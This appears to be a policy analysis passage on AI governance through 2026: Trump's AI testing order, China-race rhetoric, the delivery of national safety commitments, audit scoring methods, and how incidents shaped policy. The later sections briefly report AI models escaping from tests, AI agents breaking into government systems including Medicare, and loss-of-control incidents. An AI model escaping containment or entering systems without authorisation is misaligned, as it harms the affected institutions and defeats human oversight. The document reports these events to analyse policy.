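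The draft order would have let companies submit their models for testing up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed a new version twelve days later that allowed 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported the cut and called the result a "lighter federal touch". O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), noted that the period was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

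Trump cited China when he postponed the order, and the review period then shrank by two-thirds. No published document connects the two, and there are other explanations. Sources told Nextgov that several chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he may have cited China as a respectable reason for something he wanted anyway.

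The cut may also be smaller than it sounds. In the text the White House signed, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who receive it before the public. Fortune described the 90 days as ending with the model's release. If the draft meant public release, the government lost fewer than 60 days, because it now also has the model between the partners' access and the public release.

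The argument about China changed little else in the scheme. Participation was voluntary in both versions, and the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. A 90-day window would have had real drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and they doubted that CAISI had the staff to review so many. They still thought the drawbacks were worth accepting, and described the draft as about as modest a measure as the government could have written. If fear of losing to China weakened even a measure that modest, the fear has a strong influence on American policy.

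People who accept that there is an AI race have still disagreed about what follows from it. In a post that Transformer quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that AI safety would suffer most if another country wrote the rules for the world. He was reportedly also among those in the White House who wanted the order signed. Days before the signing ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, which goes well beyond either version of the order.

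### The same language, different rules

American safety provisions changed much more than race language between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's officials also thought they were racing China. Transformer quotes an Axios report that their every move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us". Yet Biden imposed the reporting duty on developers, along with controls on chip exports to China. Trump also treated AI as a race with China, but he dropped the reporting duty.

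Part of the explanation is that the two administrations had different races in mind. Several of Biden's officials feared that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance, which is a reason to deny chips to rivals and monitor domestic laboratories. Trump's advisers have tended to define victory as getting the world to run on American technology. One adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". A government competing for customers has less reason to monitor training runs and more reason to remove whatever slows sales. Putting both kinds of race language under a single label obscures this difference, which may matter more for safety than the strength of the language.

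The administration's practice then became stricter, though its language stayed the same. The June order still refers to "our global AI dominance". That month the government also placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and lifted them after the company added more safeguards, according to a video summary accompanying Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). By July officials were deciding which companies could have early access to the latest models, two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The models had changed since 2025. In April Anthropic had announced one that could find security flaws in much of the world's software, and officials reacted to it within weeks.

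Official language can also be a poor guide to what a government is doing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September, American officials were discussing guardrails with China while Trump publicly rejected them.

The record elsewhere is mixed. Abiri cites the EU's April 2025 action plan, which aims for global leadership, as an example of competitive thinking. Seven months later, the Commission proposed loosening the AI Act, as the hypothesis predicts, but not for frontier models. Australia gave up its mandatory guardrails in 2025 partly to attract investors, which is competition for investment more than a race against a rival power. It turned back towards binding rules after the Medicare break-in.

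China's safety provisions have become more detailed while its rivalry with the United States has continued. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the third version of the national safety framework, released in September 2026, explicitly addresses loss of control. The second version had already made preventing loss of control a principle. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system.

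Some Chinese companies have begun to adopt safety measures of the kind that race arguments treat as too great a competitive disadvantage. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Tencent published outside evaluations of its newest model's frontier risks. They started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. Even so, each such step weakens the claim that American developers cannot risk adopting safeguards because their Chinese competitors will never adopt any.

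## Which commitments were carried out

By December 2026, most governments that had promised to set up AI testing institutes had done so, but most of those that had proposed laws on frontier AI had not passed them. This fits the Wilson Center's finding that American agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document. But two American commitments, on DNA screening and chip controls, made little progress for more than a year even though the executive branch could have acted alone. Political will seems to have mattered as much as whether a government needed approval from others.

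### Delivery by kind of commitment

The table covers the nine governments compared in the previous section and counts the EU's AI Office as a testing institute.

| Kind of commitment | Governments that made it | Position by December 2026 | Who else had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a testing institute | 8 (all but China) | Seven at work, Australia's after a slow start; India's progress unclear | Usually nobody |
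| Test frontier models | The same 8 | Dozens of tests in Britain and the US; much less public evidence elsewhere | Developers, for unreleased models outside the EU |
| Make developers report large training runs or models | 3 (US, EU, South Korea) | In force in the EU and South Korea; revoked in the US | Legislatures in the EU and South Korea |
| Pass a law with duties on frontier developers, proposed by 2025 | 5 (EU, South Korea, UK, Canada, Australia) | Two passed; none in the UK, Canada or Australia | Legislature |
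| Tighten DNA screening | 1 (US) | No new rule found by August 2026 | Nobody for grant conditions |
| Tighten chip controls | 1 (US) | No major change by August 2026; new limits in November | Nobody |

Setting up AI safety institutes was the easiest commitment to carry out, because they are cheap, need no new law and meet little opposition. The American institute continued under a new president, though with a new name and remit. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Commerce Secretary gave it six tasks in June 2025, including voluntary agreements with companies and evaluations of American and foreign models. A bill to establish a similar centre in law passed the committee in 2024 but had gone no further by January 2026.

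Model testing usually depends on companies' consent, but Britain and the United States have often obtained it, so testing has gone better than the pattern would predict. In return, developers get free expert testing and better relations with the government. However, the published totals count only the tests that took place, not how often a developer refused or offered access too late to be useful.

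President Biden created the duty to report training runs by executive order, which made it easy for President Trump to revoke fifteen months later. An audit in 2024 would have counted it as a commitment carried out. The European and Korean duties were harder to create because legislatures had to approve them, and they are harder to remove for the same reason.

Two of the five governments that proposed a law on frontier developers passed one. The British and Australian governments never asked their parliaments to vote on duties for these developers, so winning a vote was not the main obstacle there.

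DNA screening is the clearest exception to the pattern, because federal agencies could have tightened their grant conditions without Congress and apparently did not. Part of the task does need Congress. A buyer can split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. The Center for Health Security recommends a shared database to catch such orders, but thinks Congress would probably have to fund it. A bill on screening standards passed the House Science Committee in both 2024 and 2025 but did not become law.

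Chip controls are another exception, because the Commerce Department writes the rules itself. The department did not announce the tighter limits until November 2026, almost sixteen months after the plan. One likely reason for the delay is that stricter controls conflicted with the administration's other aims of selling American technology abroad and reaching agreements with Beijing.

### Ways of measuring delivery

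These outcomes depend partly on who assesses them. The British government scores its own action plan on a public dashboard built by data scientists in the prime minister's office, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* In January 2026, the government rated 38 of the 50 actions (76 percent) as "met". Officials know about work that outsiders cannot see, and the dashboard gives details on every action. But the government also decides what counts as "met" and has an interest in a high score.

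Progress was weaker in some areas than the overall score suggested. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li (2026), a professor at Bayes Business School, objected that the dashboard measured activity rather than results: "If success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world." Li was referring to economic growth, but the criticism applies equally to safety, because an institute can publish every report it promised without any developer changing a model.

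Outside auditors like the Wilson Center count only what the public can verify. This keeps a government from grading itself, but the auditors may miss classified or unpublished work.

CSET (2025) keeps a third kind of record, a tracker that lists who is responsible for each main provision of the American plan, which bodies support them and what type of action they should take. It does not record whether they acted, and its data were last updated in November 2025. A journalist or congressional committee can still use it to find out whom to ask.

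Whether the testing framework under Trump's June order counts as carried out depends on the method used to assess it. Officials had to design it by 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). In August an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). A month later the government had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A government dashboard could mark this task as met, while an audit that required public proof would have to mark it as unverifiable. A tracker would only list the agencies responsible.

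### One audit, three scores

The American plan's score can vary widely depending on which of the Wilson Center's four categories count as carried out. Agencies had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Another 9 were in progress, and 33 were not publicly verifiable.

| Method | Calculation | Share "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Count only completed outputs | 7 ÷ 103 | 6.8% |
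| Add partly implemented recommendations | (7 + 54) ÷ 103 | 59.2% |
| Also leave out what nobody can verify | 61 ÷ (103 − 33) | 87.1% |

The strict count is too harsh on continuing work. Developers keep releasing new frontier models, so CAISI can never finish evaluating them, and the task might stay "partly implemented" however well the centre did it. The second count is too lenient, because a first draft gets the same credit as a finished programme.

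The third count is the most misleading. It assumes that agencies carried out the unverifiable recommendations at the same rate as the verifiable ones, which nobody can check. Agencies could also raise the score by publishing less. If they stopped publishing anything about the nine recommendations still in progress, those would become unverifiable too, and the score would rise to 61 out of 61, or 100 percent, without agencies doing any more work.

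Between 59 percent (61 of 103) and 91 percent (94 of 103) of the recommendations were at least partly implemented. The lower figure assumes that agencies did nothing on the 33 recommendations whose implementation could not be verified, and the higher figure assumes that they at least started on all of them.

### Earlier research on American agencies

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, found that US federal agencies often failed to do what AI laws and orders required. It examined two executive orders that Trump signed in his first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. These covered research, regulation and the government's own use of AI rather than catastrophic risk, but they relied on federal agencies to carry them out, as later plans do.

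The researchers went through the texts line by line and found 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They could confirm that agencies had implemented about 27 percent of the requirements and had failed to implement 16 percent by the deadline. They could not settle the other 58 percent. (The paper gives the number implemented as 11, but its percentages and total fit 12.)

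They also examined two requirements that applied to many agencies. The first was to publish a plan on regulating AI, which only 5 of 41 agencies had done. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department listed 11 statutes that gave it relevant powers. The second was to publish an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have had to publish one, 168 had no uses listed in either their own inventory or their parent body's. The failure rate is uncertain because the order did not make clear whether an agency that used no AI had to say so.

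These results show that even producing a document can be hard for a government. Nearly everything in the sample was within the government's own power, and much of it was paperwork. Yet agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, even though they were set by law, and the White House issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late. Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions about who had to comply.

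Agencies had a much better record on Biden's order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring staff that were due by March 2024. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13. The auditors had better evidence than the Stanford researchers because they could examine agency documents and interview officials. But they had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, so the result is weak evidence of how well agencies carried out the order's vaguer parts.

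A Stanford follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), found more mixed results. Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86 percent) had published either the AI compliance plan required under Biden or a statement that they did not use AI. The rate for the earlier plans on regulation had been 12 percent. The two groups of agencies differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues note that the implementation of AI requirements had attracted much more attention in the meantime.

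The plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and 9 explained how these worked. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically ask for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests to Congress.

Trump then revoked the order, although agencies had carried out most of what it required. GAO (2025) records that the White House budget office replaced its earlier guidance with two new memoranda meant to speed up the government's use and purchase of AI. The agencies' earlier work may still have been useful.

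### What events added in 2026

The plans written in 2025 contained little of the frontier policy that governments adopted in 2026. In the United States, the June order came after heightened attention to frontier models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The export control on Anthropic's model followed warnings from the company's partners, and the September accord came after models escaped from tests over the summer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee based its case for British rules on recent incidents, including agents that had broken into government systems. Australia announced its six duties after one such break-in.

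The American plan anticipated the danger but gave no procedure for acting on a dangerous model. In July, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient, but that the White House's response had "veered" from the plan and added to market uncertainty.

Improvised policy can be quick but hard for outsiders to judge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026), by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, said the government had disclosed too little about its testing process for Congress or the developers to assess its rigour or fairness. It proposed that Congress authorise a self-regulatory body to certify evaluators and enforce standards.

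Incidents also changed what some companies were willing to support. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cited six months of loss-of-control incidents and called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposed that providers check who was buying very large amounts of compute, a form of the oversight that Trump had dropped. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how such rules are written because it sells computing to other developers and builds its own models. Still, it asked for more regulation than any current American plan contains.

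### Did the institutes make the response possible?

National strategies were only partly responsible for the institutes. Sunak founded Britain's two years after the national strategy came out, and Biden's government founded the American one before Trump published his plan. The later plans kept the institutes going. Clifford's plan called for more support for AISI, and Trump's plan gave CAISI a list of tasks soon after its survival had been in doubt.

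That continuity helped in 2026, because CAISI was already testing frontier models before release when the June order was issued. The new assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations and voluntary agreements, a process that began under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Officials therefore did not have to start by persuading developers to let the government examine their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as the administration's "first direct engagement" with such testing, though it may have meant the White House itself.

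In Britain, the Cabinet Office issued the October measures jointly with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits AISI with keeping the country in touch with American and Chinese progress, though its position is becoming more delicate as calls for regulation grow. Without the institute, ministers would have relied much more on what the companies chose to tell them.

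Some responses did not need an institute. Trump's order relied on the NSA, which has its own hacking experts, and the export control relied on existing trade law. Australia's institute had barely started work when an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare system, and the government proposed a separate regulator to enforce the new duties.

The EU had the most useful preparation because its law was already in force. Its AI Office could send formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. American and British officials had more testing experience, but they still had to ask for cooperation or look for a power in another statute. An institute can tell a government that a model is dangerous, but if the developer disagrees, the government can do little without legal powers.

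Governments also cannot rely on incidents to prompt the right policies. The events of 2026 mainly involved hacking and containment failures, and most of the new measures dealt with those. No comparable incident prompted action on DNA screening, and the American commitment to strengthen it stalled. The first unmistakable incident involving an engineered pathogen could be the catastrophe itself, so a government would have to carry out its plan before anything had gone wrong.
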